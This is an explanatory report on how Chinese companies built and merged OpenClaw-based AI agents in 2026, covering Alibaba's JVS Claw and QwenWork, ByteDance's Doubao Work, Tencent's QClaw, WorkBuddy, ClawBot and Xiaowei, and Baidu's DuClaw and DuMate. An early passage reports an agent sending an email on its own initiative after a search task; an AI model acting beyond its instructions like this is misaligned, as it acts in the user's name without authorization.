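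Alibaba dropped the invitation codes for JVS Claw on 25 March and offered a seven-day free trial. Subscribers got their own cloud computer and 5 gigabytes of storage, and did not pay separately for the model, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba expands AI reach with public launch of JVS Claw* (2026). Someone with only a phone could therefore have an agent that worked on a full computer.

Zhang Xiantao, who headed JVS Claw, discussed the changes to OpenClaw in an interview, *Dialogue with Zhang Xiantao from Alibaba Cloud* (Zhou, 2026). His team kept the open-source core, wrote its own messaging layer, put a security gateway in front of the cloud computer and reworked the overall architecture. It also replaced the agent's model key every five minutes, so that a stolen key would soon stop working.

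These changes do not limit what the agent may do with a mailbox it has permission to use. When Zhang Xiantao asked his agent to search for public information about him, it found his email address and sent an email without being told to. He was "amazed", but advised users to grant only the permissions a task required. He thought the product would be better in three months and very good in six.

Zhou points out that although the core was open, the user's data and skills were all on Alibaba's cloud. The more someone trained a JVS Claw agent, the harder it became to leave. The criticism applies to most hosted versions, and this lock-in helps explain why companies wanted to offer them.

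DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace messaging app and Feishu's main competitor, followed with Wukong on 17 March. Wukong takes instructions in ordinary language and works with several models, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Joins OpenClaw-Driven AI Agent Race With Wukong Platform* (2026). DingTalk developed it for companies, whereas JVS Claw was a personal assistant.

This range exists partly because the products serve different customers. For example, Wukong does not suit a programmer who wants free software to modify, and someone who has only a phone cannot use QoderWork. But QoderWork and Wukong were both for office work. This overlap came partly from what the Chinese industry calls "internal horse racing" (内部赛马), in which a company lets teams build rival products and then backs the strongest. 凤凰网 writes that QoderWork and Wukong had been in such a race. Alibaba set up a group to bring its AI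 units together, Alibaba Token Hub, only the day before Wukong's launch.

Alibaba's product names became confusing even for people who followed the company. Alibaba also had HiClaw, an open-source system in which one manager agent assigns work to several others. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's new CoPaw 1.0 targets local AI deployment with enhanced security* (2026) reported that CoPaw could now work as part of HiClaw. When Alibaba Cloud announced that a paid version of HiClaw was coming, it warned readers that "Any xxxClaw on Alibaba Cloud" was a different product.

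### Phone makers, model vendors and other firms

Honor's Lobster Universe platform lets owners use agents on phones, tablets and PCs by talking to Honor's voice assistant. Huawei's Xiaoyi Claw also works across devices, and can edit documents, prepare presentations and reply to emails. Huawei already used Xiaoyi as the single assistant across its HarmonyOS devices, which 凤凰网 says spared it from having to merge assistants later. Xiaomi's miclaw was the most limited of the three in March because only test participants could use it.

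Moonshot AI had Kimi Claw, and MiniMax had its own version by 10 March. Both companies also sold models to their competitors' customers. ArkClaw offered Kimi and MiniMax, and CnTechPost's *Baidu releases DuClaw as its 'OpenClaw', joining fierce Chinese AI race* reported that DuClaw did too. A model vendor could therefore gain from the craze even when users chose another company's agent.

Yicai's list also includes Youdao, which had LobsterAI, as well as the security software company 360, the online retailer JD.com and the food delivery company Meituan. Zhang says the last three had OpenClaw versions but describes none of their products, so their presence on the list is weak evidence that they had built substantial agents.

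### How Alibaba and ByteDance merged their agents

Alibaba released another agent, MuleRun, on 20 May, before it started to combine its agents. MuleRun is an "always-on AI workforce" whose agents, or "mules", run code and automate tasks. *China’s platform economy is an AI deployment engine*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called it Alibaba's polished response to the craze that OpenClaw had started.

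MuleRun was a separate product for about two months. On 27 July, Alibaba merged it with QoderWork and Wukong to form QwenWork, according to Yicai's *China’s ByteDance, Alibaba Merge AI Office Tools in Push to Commercialize AI*. Chen Yusen, the new head of DingTalk, took charge.

Alibaba chose its own program, QoderWork, as the base for office work, and since March had been adding features that had made lobsters popular. Release notes published by Qoder (2026) show that QoderWork became able to operate other programs on macOS in late May and on Windows in early June. On 16 June it began to remember users' preferences and projects across conversations, much as OpenClaw had done from the start.

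ByteDance reorganised three days later. The team that made Feishu joined the team behind Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, under Doubao's head, Zhao Qi. Feishu's marketing, sales and customer service staff joined their counterparts at Volcano Engine in a new unit under Tan Dai. ByteDance said that Feishu's existing products and services would not change (李, 2026, *字节跳动调整AI业务组织 整合飞书、豆包与火山引擎To B能力*).

More than 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter also bought its AI products, 李 reports. The figure, released with the reorganisation, does not measure how much customers used those products, but it suggests that a separate sales force for each product made little sense.

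There was also a practical reason to combine the chatbot with the office software. An agent inside Feishu can start from the minutes of the last meeting instead of needing the user to explain the project. Tencent was moving QClaw into WorkBuddy, and Wallstreetcn's *Seizing the Enterprise Agent Gateway* (2026) presents this and the changes at ByteDance and Alibaba as a contest to become the place where office workers begin their tasks. According to Semafor, the companies sought business customers because they were still struggling to make a profit from AI and businesses were more lucrative than the public.

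On 25 August, ByteDance launched Doubao Work, which combines its workplace agents with Feishu. The company told Caixin that existing users would keep their rights and services (*ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao*, 2026).

Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance built its new office product around its main OpenClaw-based agent. Alibaba's JVS Claw was not among the three agents in QwenWork. Alibaba Cloud developed it for organisations as JVS Claw Teams, which lets an employer distribute its own skills to all its agents and manage their security centrally. ByteDance's ArkClaw belonged to Volcano Engine, whose documentation lists it as a benefit of the Coding Plan. Volcano Engine's customers can also connect the original OpenClaw to ByteDance's models and run it themselves.

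## Tencent's QClaw, WorkBuddy and the link to WeChat

Tencent had more reason than Alibaba or ByteDance to welcome a move from chatbots to agents, because it was well behind both in chatbots. Its chatbot, Yuanbao, had 109 million users in March, against 315 million for ByteDance's Doubao, according to figures from The Information that Gordon cites. Tencent had tried to catch up by adding DeepSeek's R1 model to Yuanbao, sending it users from WeChat and giving away 1 billion yuan in cash, but the gains did not last. 郝 and 黄 (2026) report in *腾讯的AI闭环，在下一个WorkBuddy* that Yuanbao had reached 114 million monthly users but was down to 37 million by September, when Doubao had 419 million.

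People give instructions to OpenClaw agents through messaging apps, and Tencent was strong in messaging. It owned WeChat, with about 1.4 billion users, as well as QQ and the workplace app WeCom. On 18 March its chief executive, Pony Ma, said that OpenClaw let Tencent draw on this whole range of products in a way that chatbots had not, according to Caixin's *As AI Agents Take Off, Tencent Sees Its Edge* (2026).

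Agents also threatened WeChat. Sun (2026) argued in *Tencent QClaw* that people will open each app less often if an agent can work across many programs. Tencent tied its agent to WeChat so that people would still start there. Tencent's share of the time people spent in China's top 50 apps was already falling, from about 32% in April 2025 to 30.8% a year later, while ByteDance's rose from about 32% to 38.3%, according to Nomura figures quoted by 郝 and 黄. Short video probably explains much of that shift, but it still made Tencent's managers less willing to wait.

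Building an agent that could run on other companies' models was much quicker for Tencent than improving its own models. In late 2025 it hired Yao Shunyu, a 28-year-old former OpenAI researcher, as its chief AI scientist. He shifted work on Hunyuan, Tencent's own family of models, from benchmark scores to what the company's products needed. Caixin reports that Tencent's capital spending in 2025 was 79 billion yuan ($11.5 billion), less than its rivals spent, partly because of US restrictions on chips.

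Lu reports in *Tencent unveils five OpenClaw agents in race to control AI interfaces* that senior managers offered teams unlimited computing power and staff for projects that put AI into products or created new AI tools. Several teams built competing products at once, a practice known as "horse racing" that Alibaba also used. Ma was still not satisfied after the spring releases. In May he told shareholders that Tencent had thought a year earlier that it was aboard the ship, but then found that the ship leaked. He said the company was now standing on board but could not yet sit down.

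### Five tools by mid-March

On 11 March Ma posted that Tencent had local, cloud and enterprise "lobsters". Lu counted five tools: a ready-made OpenClaw server, links from OpenClaw to QQ and to WeCom, and the desktop agents WorkBuddy and QClaw.

News reports often used "launched" for products that few people could use. Caixin's *Tencent Moves to Bring OpenClaw AI Assistant Into WeChat* (2026) begins by saying that Tencent had launched QClaw, a tool to connect OpenClaw to WeChat, but the summary published with the article says that internal testing had yet to begin. The table therefore separates the stages of release.

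| Product | Limited test | General release | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw template on Lighthouse | – | By 10 March | Tencent reported over 100,000 users in March |
| WorkBuddy | From 6 February, among employees | 9 March | Became Tencent's main agent for office work |
| QClaw | By 10 March; more places from 18 March | About late March, as a public test version | Due to close on 24 December |
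| ClawBot | – | 22 March | An OpenClaw update disabled it on 24 March; newer versions work |
| ClawPro | – | 2 April | – |
| QClaw outside China | From 21 April, with 20,000 places | – | – |
| Xiaowei, WeChat's own assistant | From 21 June | None by 18 November | 30 million daily users during the test |

The OpenClaw template on Lighthouse, Tencent's server rental service, lets one account manage several agents. Tencent said that more than 100,000 customers had used Lighthouse to deploy OpenClaw. The 500 or so installations at its headquarters on 6 March make up at most 0.5% of these, so nearly all the customers must have signed up online. The figure probably includes some who tried an agent and then stopped using it.

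The links to QQ and WeCom let people who already had an OpenClaw agent reach it from a Tencent app. QQ's came on 7 March. WeCom's followed a day or two later and took three steps to set up, according to CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* (2026). On 17 March Tencent also let users bring OpenClaw agents into group chats in Yuanbao, DoNews reports.

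### WorkBuddy

WorkBuddy is a desktop agent for office tasks such as finding information, analysing data and writing reports. The team behind CodeBuddy, Tencent Cloud's tool for programmers, developed it, and more than 2,000 employees used it before the release. It came with over 20 skills and a choice of Chinese models: Tencent's Hunyuan, DeepSeek, Zhipu's GLM, Kimi and MiniMax. Users could send it instructions from WeCom, and it also worked with QQ and the rival office apps Feishu and DingTalk, according to Chen, in *Tencent launches WorkBuddy AI agent as OpenClaw craze spreads*.

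TechNode's *Tencent launches OpenClaw-like workplace AI agent WorkBuddy* (2026) describes the product more accurately than Caixin, which called it Tencent's "own enterprise version of OpenClaw". WorkBuddy accepts OpenClaw skills, but it shares its architecture, accounts and billing with CodeBuddy. Its internal test began on 6 February, a month before the queue in Shenzhen. Tencent may have hurried the release because of the craze, but the product was already well advanced.

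CodeBuddy's developers had worked on site at customers' offices, where they sat in on meetings, installed the software and changed it in response to complaints, 郝 and 黄 write. That experience was also useful for building an agent meant to do office work, and the QClaw team had much less time to gain similar experience.

### QClaw and the route from WeChat to the computer

QClaw was for individuals. It came from the team that makes Tencent PC Manager, a Windows security and maintenance program, and not from the WeChat team. Shu Yu, who led the product, said it began as a tool for Tencent's own staff during the OpenClaw boom and took about two weeks to develop. The Chinese outlet Z Finance was the first to report on it, on Sunday 8 March, describing a package that installed OpenClaw on a computer and connected it to WeChat and QQ, according to CnTechPost's *Tencent tests QClaw to ride global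 OpenClaw wave* (2026).

WeChat was QClaw's main attraction. In a version that Tencent released to testers on 18 March, the user controlled it from a mini-program, one of the small apps that run inside WeChat. Sun used it to delete old screenshots from a computer's desktop. Because QClaw uses OpenClaw's code, such a command should travel as follows:

1. The user opens the QClaw mini-program on a phone and types a request to delete all the screenshots on the desktop.
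2. The message goes through Tencent's servers to the QClaw program on the computer, which must be switched on and online.
3. QClaw sends the request to a language model, along with the usual instructions and history.
4. The model returns a tool call, for example a command that lists the image files on the desktop. The first time, QClaw asks for permission to use the computer's storage.
5. QClaw runs the command and sends the list to the model. The model picks out the screenshots and returns a second call, which deletes them.
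6. QClaw carries out the deletion and reports it to the model, which writes a short confirmation. This goes back through Tencent's servers and appears on the phone.

In Sun's test the computer deleted 12 screenshots in about 10 seconds. WeChat only carries text and files in both directions, while the agent works on the computer.

Tencent gave testers 40 million free tokens a day for QClaw's default model. They could import skills from GitHub or describe a skill in ordinary language and have QClaw write it. A page of ready-made tasks helped people who didn't know what to ask for. The program showed an animated lobster working in a pixel-art cabin.

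Tencent's speed led to a dispute with OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger. On 12 March he complained that SkillHub, Tencent's site for skills, had copied data without contacting him and had driven up his costs, DoNews reports. Tencent apologised and offered technical and financial help, but said that its requests had totalled only 1 gigabyte and that SkillHub reduced the load on the original service. Three days later it became an official sponsor of OpenClaw. Little money was involved, but Tencent was building a business on a small project without having considered that project's costs.

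### ClawBot, a contact in WeChat

QClaw let people reach Tencent's own agent from WeChat, and ClawBot, which Tencent released on Sunday 22 March, let them reach the original OpenClaw. ClawBot appears in WeChat as a contact that users message as they would a friend, according to *Tencent Debuts ClawBot to Take on Agentic AI from Alibaba, Baidu* (Mo and Woo, 2026). The WeChat team itself maintains the plug-in, according to OpenClaw's documentation, so ClawBot was a more official link to WeChat than QClaw.

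Before then, people who wanted OpenClaw in WeChat had used unofficial extensions and risked restrictions on their accounts. The official plug-in needed WeChat 8.0.70 or later, according to IT Services Circle's *Connect OpenClaw AI Bot to WeChat Using the New ClawBot Plugin*. The user typed an installation command on the computer that ran OpenClaw, then scanned a QR code with a phone. This was simpler than building a Feishu bot, but it still required a working copy of OpenClaw and a terminal.

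After the scan, the plug-in stores a login token on the computer and checks for messages by long polling. The computer sends Tencent's server a request for new messages, and the server holds the request open until a message arrives or the time runs out. The computer always starts the connection, so it does not have to accept incoming connections from the internet. The plug-in passes each message to the Gateway, and the answer returns the same way. QClaw probably uses a similar method.

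The plug-in lets users exchange text, images, voice messages, files and video with the agent, and connect several WeChat accounts to one copy of OpenClaw, according to its description, *openclaw-weixin*. New senders need the owner's approval. The plug-in supports only one-to-one chats, so a family or team cannot put the agent in its WeChat group.

ClawBot also gives the agent very little control over WeChat itself. *WeChat now supports OpenClaw integration*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, described it as limited to chat. The documented functions cover messages between the user and the agent, and do not include reading the user's other conversations, ordering through mini-programs or paying. For example, a user could ask the agent through ClawBot to write a report on a home computer, but not to book a taxi in WeChat.

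The same review found that ClawBot could connect to hosted versions of OpenClaw, including one that ran on ByteDance's Doubao model. Tencent had therefore let a competitor's agent into WeChat, its most valuable app, though users could only chat with it. This was a notable concession because Tencent had long kept other firms' AI services out of the app.

ClawBot worked for two days before the OpenClaw update of 24 March disabled it. OpenClaw's developers had rebuilt the plug-in system, and they promised a quick repair. Version 1 of the WeChat plug-in now supports OpenClaw releases before 2026.3.22, and version 2 supports that release and later ones, according to OpenClaw's documentation. The plug-in checks that the versions are compatible when it starts and alerts the user if they are not.

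Because of a later bug, a helper process belonging to the WeChat plug-in could try to shut down the Gateway that had started it. On some systems, the Gateway then restarted repeatedly. OpenClaw's developers have since fixed this bug as well.

Both faults arose because Tencent wrote the plug-in and other people wrote OpenClaw, so an update from either side could break the connection. Tencent packaged OpenClaw in QClaw, which meant it could test a new version before passing it on to users. WorkBuddy avoided the problem almost entirely because it did not depend on OpenClaw's code.

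### How WorkBuddy replaced QClaw

Tencent's next release, on 2 April, was ClawPro, a platform for companies to set up their own OpenClaw-style agents in about 10 minutes. It has three levels of control over token use and four layers of security, and prices start at around 100 yuan, according to DoNews. An employer that would not let staff install QClaw on their own might accept agents whose spending and permissions it could manage centrally.

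Tencent began testing QClaw abroad on 21 April, with 20,000 places in Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Users could control it from WhatsApp or Telegram, and choose among several international models or connect their own. Tencent (2026) said that setup took three minutes and that the team had made more than 80 changes to the Chinese version in the month since its public test began. It also said that QClaw processed all data "within the user environment", but as with other local versions, text sent to an outside model still leaves the computer.

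By then QClaw had lost much of what set it apart from WorkBuddy. Sun reported on 18 March that WorkBuddy could also connect directly to WeChat. Tencent now had two desktop agents that users could control through WeChat, both from its Cloud and Smart Industries Group. Sun expected the company to use the free QClaw to get the public used to agents, then make money from WorkBuddy and Lighthouse servers.

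In July the technology outlet Leiphone reported that Tencent was merging its QClaw and WorkBuddy teams. According to 0dev's automated summary, *Tencent Consolidates Workbuddy and QClaw AI Agent Product Teams*, the QClaw team moved into the cloud department responsible for WorkBuddy, and QClaw itself was to continue.

On 24 September the QClaw team announced that the service would close on 24 December, and it immediately stopped new registrations and subscription sales. Users could claim refunds for unused time. They could also transfer their data to WorkBuddy, and Tencent offered 1,000 credits to those who did, 凤凰网 reports. After the closing date, only the backup and transfer functions will work, according to 环球网's *腾讯QClaw微信远程办公AI助手宣布将于12月24日正式停止运营* (2026).

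Tencent said it wanted to pool its resources and offer a better agent. This is believable, because the products overlapped so much and the company had closed or absorbed several other AI products in the previous two years. The closure suggests that Tencent saw more money in office work than in a personal agent, but it is weak evidence that people disliked QClaw.

Martin Lau, Tencent's president, gave the commercial reasons in November. Tencent had long been cautious about selling software to Chinese companies, partly because so many used pirated copies. An AI service is much harder to pirate, and Lau thought WorkBuddy now did enough useful jobs for companies to pay for it. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026) reports that he compared it with online games, where players can keep buying items as long as they want more. Some WorkBuddy customers were spending up to 40,000 yuan a month on tokens, which a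 fixed-fee software subscription would not have allowed.

By then WorkBuddy was at the centre of Tencent's office products. In October the company linked it closely with WeCom, so that people could use one account for both and Tencent could offer the agent to the 14 million companies on WeCom. On 29 October it added Buddy One, which connects WorkBuddy to Tencent's documents, meetings and online storage, and to customers' own systems and other companies' agents. WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users by November. Tencent's most successful answer to OpenClaw was therefore a program that its cloud division had built separately, much as Alibaba chose QoderWork over JVS Claw.

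### WeChat's own agent

The most ambitious plan in March was for an agent inside WeChat. The Information reported on 10 March that Tencent was working on one. According to Lu, it would use WeChat's millions of mini-programs to order groceries or call a taxi, with internal tests around the middle of the year and perhaps a wider launch in the third quarter. Tencent did not comment. A person at the company said work had begun in 2025, and that the model was less of a problem than security, access controls and keeping the service stable for over a billion users.

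QClaw lets people control a computer remotely through WeChat, whereas an agent inside WeChat can act on the services in the app itself. QClaw might lose someone's files by mistake, while WeChat's agent might send a message to the wrong person or place an unwanted order.

Tencent opened WeChat in stages. In early June it agreed to let phone makers' assistants send commands to the app, with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo due to support the feature. *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent* (Chang, 2026) reports that this reversed the company's earlier reluctance.

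By 1 September, WeChat Pay's AI AgentPay Card worked with OpenClaw, so an agent could suggest a paid service, order it and start the payment in one conversation. The card holds money separately from the user's main account, and the user must confirm each payment on a phone, according to TechNode's *WeChat Pay expands AI AgentPay Card to DeepSeek Harness and OpenClaw* (2026). An attacker who tricks the agent would therefore still need the owner to approve the purchase. The card could be used to buy more than 700 paid skills on SkillHub, far less than people can buy through WeChat.

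Tencent began testing WeChat's own agent, Xiaowei (小微), with a small group on 21 June. Users can type or speak to it, and it can start a call, draft a message or find a service among the mini-programs. It runs mainly on the WeChat team's own language model and uses DeepSeek for some questions. Tencent was aiming for a full public release in the third quarter, according to *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026).

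Xiaowei's usefulness depends on the businesses that own the mini-programs. Tencent offered them two ways to take part, according to 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天*, an article labelled as AI-generated. In the automatic mode, the owner gives permission and WeChat's AI reads the program's code and operates its pages as a customer would. In the development mode, the owner divides the service into separate functions, such as finding a shop, looking up a drink and placing an order, then writes a skill with instructions for Xiaowei on how to combine them. The development mode gives the business more control but takes much more work.

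Large companies such as the travel agency Ctrip and the ride-hailing company Didi joined early. Smaller mini-program owners had reason to hesitate, because a customer who orders through Xiaowei may never open the mini-program, and an owner who relies on advertising then earns nothing. In late October Tencent was not yet accepting skills from most developers for review. Xiaowei did fairly well at short tasks such as ordering a coffee, but much worse at tasks with more than three steps.

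The third quarter passed without a full release. On 18 November Tencent said it was still widening the test, and its public relations director, Zhang Jun, gave a user figure for the first time, 30 million a day, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026). That is about 2% of WeChat's 1.45 billion monthly users, though it would be a very large audience for almost any other AI product. 降噪NoNoise (2026) wrote in *腾讯不能只有WorkBuddy* that cost, permissions and privacy were still holding Xiaowei back. In March, the person inside Tencent had already named access controls as a difficulty.

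## Baidu's DuClaw, DuMate, RedClaw and smart speakers

Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, took an early lead in chatbots in 2023 with Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT. By March 2026 it had lost that lead to ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters described Baidu's agents as an attempt to catch up.

Agents also threatened Baidu's main source of income, the advertisements it shows beside search results, because an agent searching for its user has no reason to click on them. The business was already shrinking. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in 11.9 billion yuan, 22% less than a year earlier, and the Baidu app's monthly users fell from 708 million to 604 million over the same year, according to 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026). OpenClaw probably caused very little of this, since chatbots had been answering questions directly for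 three years. But Bloomberg reported in March that Baidu was betting on OpenClaw to offset the decline, according to an excerpt in the newsletter Ben's Bites.

### From the Baidu app to DuClaw

On 14 February, Baidu's main app began letting users start OpenClaw with one tap, making it one of the first mainstream Chinese apps to do so, according to CnTechPost. The app had hundreds of millions of users, but the OpenClaw craze began three weeks later, with a queue outside Tencent. Baidu had launched the feature at a poor time, just before the Spring Festival holiday, and most of the app's users had presumably never heard of OpenClaw.

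DuClaw followed on 11 March, the same day Baidu's engineers installed OpenClaw for visitors at what Global Voices called the "lobster market" outside the company's Beijing headquarters. TechNode (2026) reported that Baidu's cloud division aimed DuClaw at people with no experience of technical setup.

DuClaw's first month cost 17.8 yuan ($2.59) in March, as part of a package with the Coding Plan of Qianfan, Baidu's platform for selling access to models. The ordinary price was 142 yuan a month. A year at these prices would have cost about 1,580 yuan, three times the usual fee for an installer's visit, though DuClaw's price included the server.

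DuClaw came with skills for Baidu's search engine, its online encyclopedia Baike, and Baidu Scholar, which finds academic papers. Although Baidu has its own Ernie models, the models it named at the launch all came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax. This suggests that Baidu expected customers to come for a convenient server and a good search tool, and to prefer another company's model.

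At first DuClaw worked only on the web, so users had to open a browser page to give their agent an order and missed much of what had made OpenClaw attractive. Baidu planned to connect DuClaw later to its rivals' workplace apps, WeCom, DingTalk and Feishu.

### The family of 17 March

At an event in Beijing on 17 March about its lobster strategy, Baidu presented a "family of lobsters" for the cloud, desktop, phone and home. The trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) also lists a "security lobster". The table shows what Baidu offered in March. A dash means the launch reports give no details.

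| Product | Where it runs | Baidu services it brings | Price | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuClaw | Baidu's servers, through a browser | Search, Baike, Scholar | 17.8 yuan for the first month, then 142 yuan, with the Coding Plan | People without technical skills |
| DuMate | The user's computer | – | – | Office workers, especially in companies |
| RedClaw | A phone | – | – | People who want one assistant for several apps |
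| Xiaodu speakers | The home, as a voice control for agents elsewhere | – | – | Households that own a speaker |

Baidu released DuMate on 22 March. The agent could convert and process files in batches, analyse data and carry a job from one office program to another. It came with a sandbox and controls over what it was allowed to do.

It is unclear from the launch coverage how much of OpenClaw is in DuMate. 中国电子报 calls it a new product that Baidu developed itself, while DoNews called it the first full-strength Chinese OpenClaw for companies in a headline. Both could be true if Baidu built its own program around OpenClaw's core, as Alibaba did with JVS Claw. 中国电子报's description is slightly more believable because companies had a commercial reason in March to stress a connection to OpenClaw.

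RedClaw is very probably the English name of an Android app that Baidu released a few days before the event, and that DoNews calls 红手指Operator ("Red Finger Operator"). It carries out spoken instructions across several apps, for example to call a taxi or order a takeaway, and it can work with OpenClaw on a PC.

Baidu also published skills for users of other companies' OpenClaw-based agents. One, Miaoda App Builder, lets an agent delegate writing an app to Miaoda, Baidu's no-code development tool. Another gives the agent access to Famou, which improves algorithms by running many experiments, and four more are for marketing.

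The search skill was the most successful. It had 36,000 downloads by 13 March and more than 45,000 by the event four days later, which made it the most downloaded official skill from any search engine. That is a narrow category, and downloads are weak evidence of later use. But agents need a way to search the web, and the skill let Baidu provide one even to people who had chosen Tencent's or Zhipu's agent.

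### A spoken order, step by step

Baidu's boldest promise was that its devices would work together. Suppose someone in the kitchen tells a Xiaodu speaker to turn the sales figures on the computer in the study into a presentation. Several of the necessary parts existed in March, and others did not:

1. The speaker recognises the words and passes the request to an agent. Baidu only promised this step. Reuters wrote that the speakers "will integrate" OpenClaw, and 中国电子报 also used the future tense.
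2. DuMate, on the computer, finds the files and analyses the figures. Baidu presented this function at the event, and customers could use it from 22 March.
3. DuMate makes the presentation. Baidu presented this too, as one of the tasks for which it had designed its agents.
4. The user checks the result on a phone. DuMate had no mobile edition until May.
5. The speaker announces that the job is done. This was again a promise, part of what Baidu described as a complete chain of online and offline tasks.

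Bloomberg's description of the Xiaodu devices as voice-controlled remotes is accurate, because the speaker itself would do very little of the work and the computer would have to be switched on. The speaker would add even less when ordering coffee. RedClaw already accepted spoken orders on the phone, so the speaker would only save the user from picking up the phone.

The benefit to Baidu was clearer. Claw Times pointed out that the company could bring agents to people who already owned its speakers, without selling them a new device.

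### Shen Dou's claim and his warning

Shen Dou, the executive vice-president who runs Baidu's cloud business, told the audience on 17 March that the technology could become "an operating-system-level capability for a new era". He expected it to open up almost all hardware and remove the barriers between devices.

An operating system lets a program save a file whatever make of disk the computer has. An agent might similarly let people ask for a result without knowing which app or device would produce it. Shen also expected skills to break traditional software into smaller pieces, and data from people's use of OpenClaw to improve the models and in turn the agents.

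At the same event, Shen said the lobster "makes mistakes, takes detours and sometimes even complicates simple things". This is a serious problem for his larger claim, because people rely on an operating system to work practically every time. If an agent got each of the five steps in the kitchen example right 95% of the time, the whole order would succeed only about 77% of the time. Shen did not contradict himself, though, because he was talking about the future, and better models can reduce such errors.

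The barriers between devices are harder to remove, because many of them are commercial. Baidu can connect its own speakers to its own desktop agent, but it cannot give that agent control of WeChat or a rival's phone. In March, Tencent let outside agents into WeChat only to chat. Shen's prediction is quite plausible for the products of a single company or a group of partners, but for it to hold for "almost all hardware", competitors would have to cooperate, and they had little reason to.

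### A forum closed to people

Baidu also owns Tieba, a large site of single-topic discussion forums. On 13 March, a forum called 抓虾吧 (roughly "shrimp-catching forum") opened there. Only AI agents may post in it. By 30 March it had 40,000 followers.

The idea resembles Moltbook, the social network for agents. On Tieba, the ban on human posts caused an argument over whether agents should have their own community and whether what happens there is real social contact. Baidu's customer service said only that it would follow up.

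A rule that only agents may post is hard to enforce, because owners set their agents to post and can dictate every word. Follower counts are also a poor guide to the agents' activity, since people can follow a forum even if they can't post in it.

### DuMate as an office agent

By late 2026 DuMate was the most important of these products to Baidu. Its Chinese name is 百度搭子 (*Bǎidù dāzi*). A *dazi* is a companion for one particular activity, such as lunch or the gym.

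Baidu launched DuMate's mobile app on 13 May at its annual developer conference, according to KrASIA's *Baidu launches DuMate mobile app* (2026). Tasks now synchronised between phone and PC, so users could start a job away from their desks. DuMate could also use Baidu's search, Miaoda and Famou. In its announcement, Baidu (2026) called the March release an "MVP" (minimum viable product), a first version with just enough functions to test with customers.

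At the conference Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, proposed "daily active agents" as a new measure of the industry's success. He argued that tokens measure cost, not value, and that it was better to count the agents that were working and delivering results. He predicted that the number could eventually pass 10 billion worldwide. His criticism of token counts is fair, but his measure would be difficult to apply. An OpenClaw agent that wakes every half hour and finds nothing to do is technically active, and someone would have to decide which results count.

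A version for companies followed in June. In early August Baidu began to merge dodo, the agent its employees used to summarise meetings and search email, into DuMate, and moved dodo's developers to the DuMate team, according to TechNode's *Baidu Reportedly Folds Internal Agent dodo into Baidu Dazi* (2026). Baidu had sold DuClaw in a package with Qianfan's Coding Plan in March, but in August its cloud business reportedly separated its agents from its sale of models. It turned its platform division into a division for agents and moved Qianfan elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Baidu Cloud reportedly separates its AI agent and MaaS businesses* (2026).

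On 27 August Baidu released 15 industry kits and 96 professional skills for DuMate, for jobs such as assessing business loans, preparing bids and reviewing contracts. Li Jingqiu, the product's architect, said that office agents could hardly outdo one another at ordinary documents, spreadsheets and slides, so competition would move to specialist work. Baidu added that companies tended to try several suppliers and compare them, according to Caixin's *百度智能体应用“百度搭子”主攻专业办公 发布15个行业套件* (2026). Customers who are also testing WorkBuddy may well stop using DuMate.

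Baidu also launched a public ranking of agents by whether they deliver usable work, according to TechNode's *Baidu launches DuMateBench benchmark for real-world AI agent delivery* (2026). Baidu makes DuMate, the product the test is named after, so a high place for DuMate would be weak evidence of its quality.

In September Baidu said that the number of DuMate users had grown ninefold in a month, while requests for finished work had grown 4.3-fold, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *百度搭子用戶按月增9倍 推企業版移動端和智能體開發平台*. The average user was therefore making only about half as many requests as before, as one would expect when most users are new.

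Baidu later reported an even larger increase for September as a whole, more than 30-fold over August. It said it had done this without heavy advertising or directing users from its big apps, according to ITBear's *百度度目月活环比增超30倍 企业版加速落地* (2026). The research company QuestMobile put DuMate at 9.77 million monthly users in September, behind WorkBuddy with 32.35 million and ahead of Alibaba's office agent with 7.9 million, as 杨 reported in *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026). If Baidu and QuestMobile count users in a similar way, DuMate had only about 300,000 monthly users in August, five months after its release, and most of its users arrived long after the lobster craze.

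In October, QuestMobile named three office agents, from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the smallest of which had 19.3 million users, according to 界面新闻's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026). Baidu had probably fallen behind ByteDance's Doubao Work, which had existed only since late August. DuMate may still have continued to grow, because the market was expanding quickly.

Seyfferth (2026) writes in *Warum verdient Baidus KI-Büroagent Dazi jetzt Geld?* that sales to companies rose so fast that Baidu raised DuMate's target for the year three- to fivefold. But Baidu's revenue from AI applications in the third quarter was 2.6 billion yuan, about the same as a year earlier and 1% more than in the previous quarter. A small product can beat its target without noticeably changing a total of that size.

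Baidu's announcement of its May conference covers DuMate at length and does not mention DuClaw, RedClaw or the Xiaodu speakers. Baidu may well have kept all three running, but it was putting its new functions, staff and sales effort into DuMate.

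## Why the agents use so many tokens and what a task costs

Many people in China only noticed that OpenClaw's language model cost money when their first token bills arrived. In a test at Fudan University in Shanghai, OpenClaw used an average of 1.9 million tokens, about as much text as 15 novels, the first time it did an easy task. Nearly all of these tokens are text the model reads, and most of that is text it already read a few seconds earlier.

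### What OpenClaw sends with every call

A language model retains nothing between calls, so with every call OpenClaw resends its instructions, its lists of tools and skills, the memory files and the whole conversation, including every tool result. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the files from the working folder can take up to 12,000 characters each and 60,000 in total, or about 15,000 tokens in English. The list of skills is usually smaller. For an agent with 50 skills, such as Zhipu's AutoClaw, it would take about 1,200 tokens plus the names, descriptions and locations. The daily notes normally stay on the disk until the model retrieves them.

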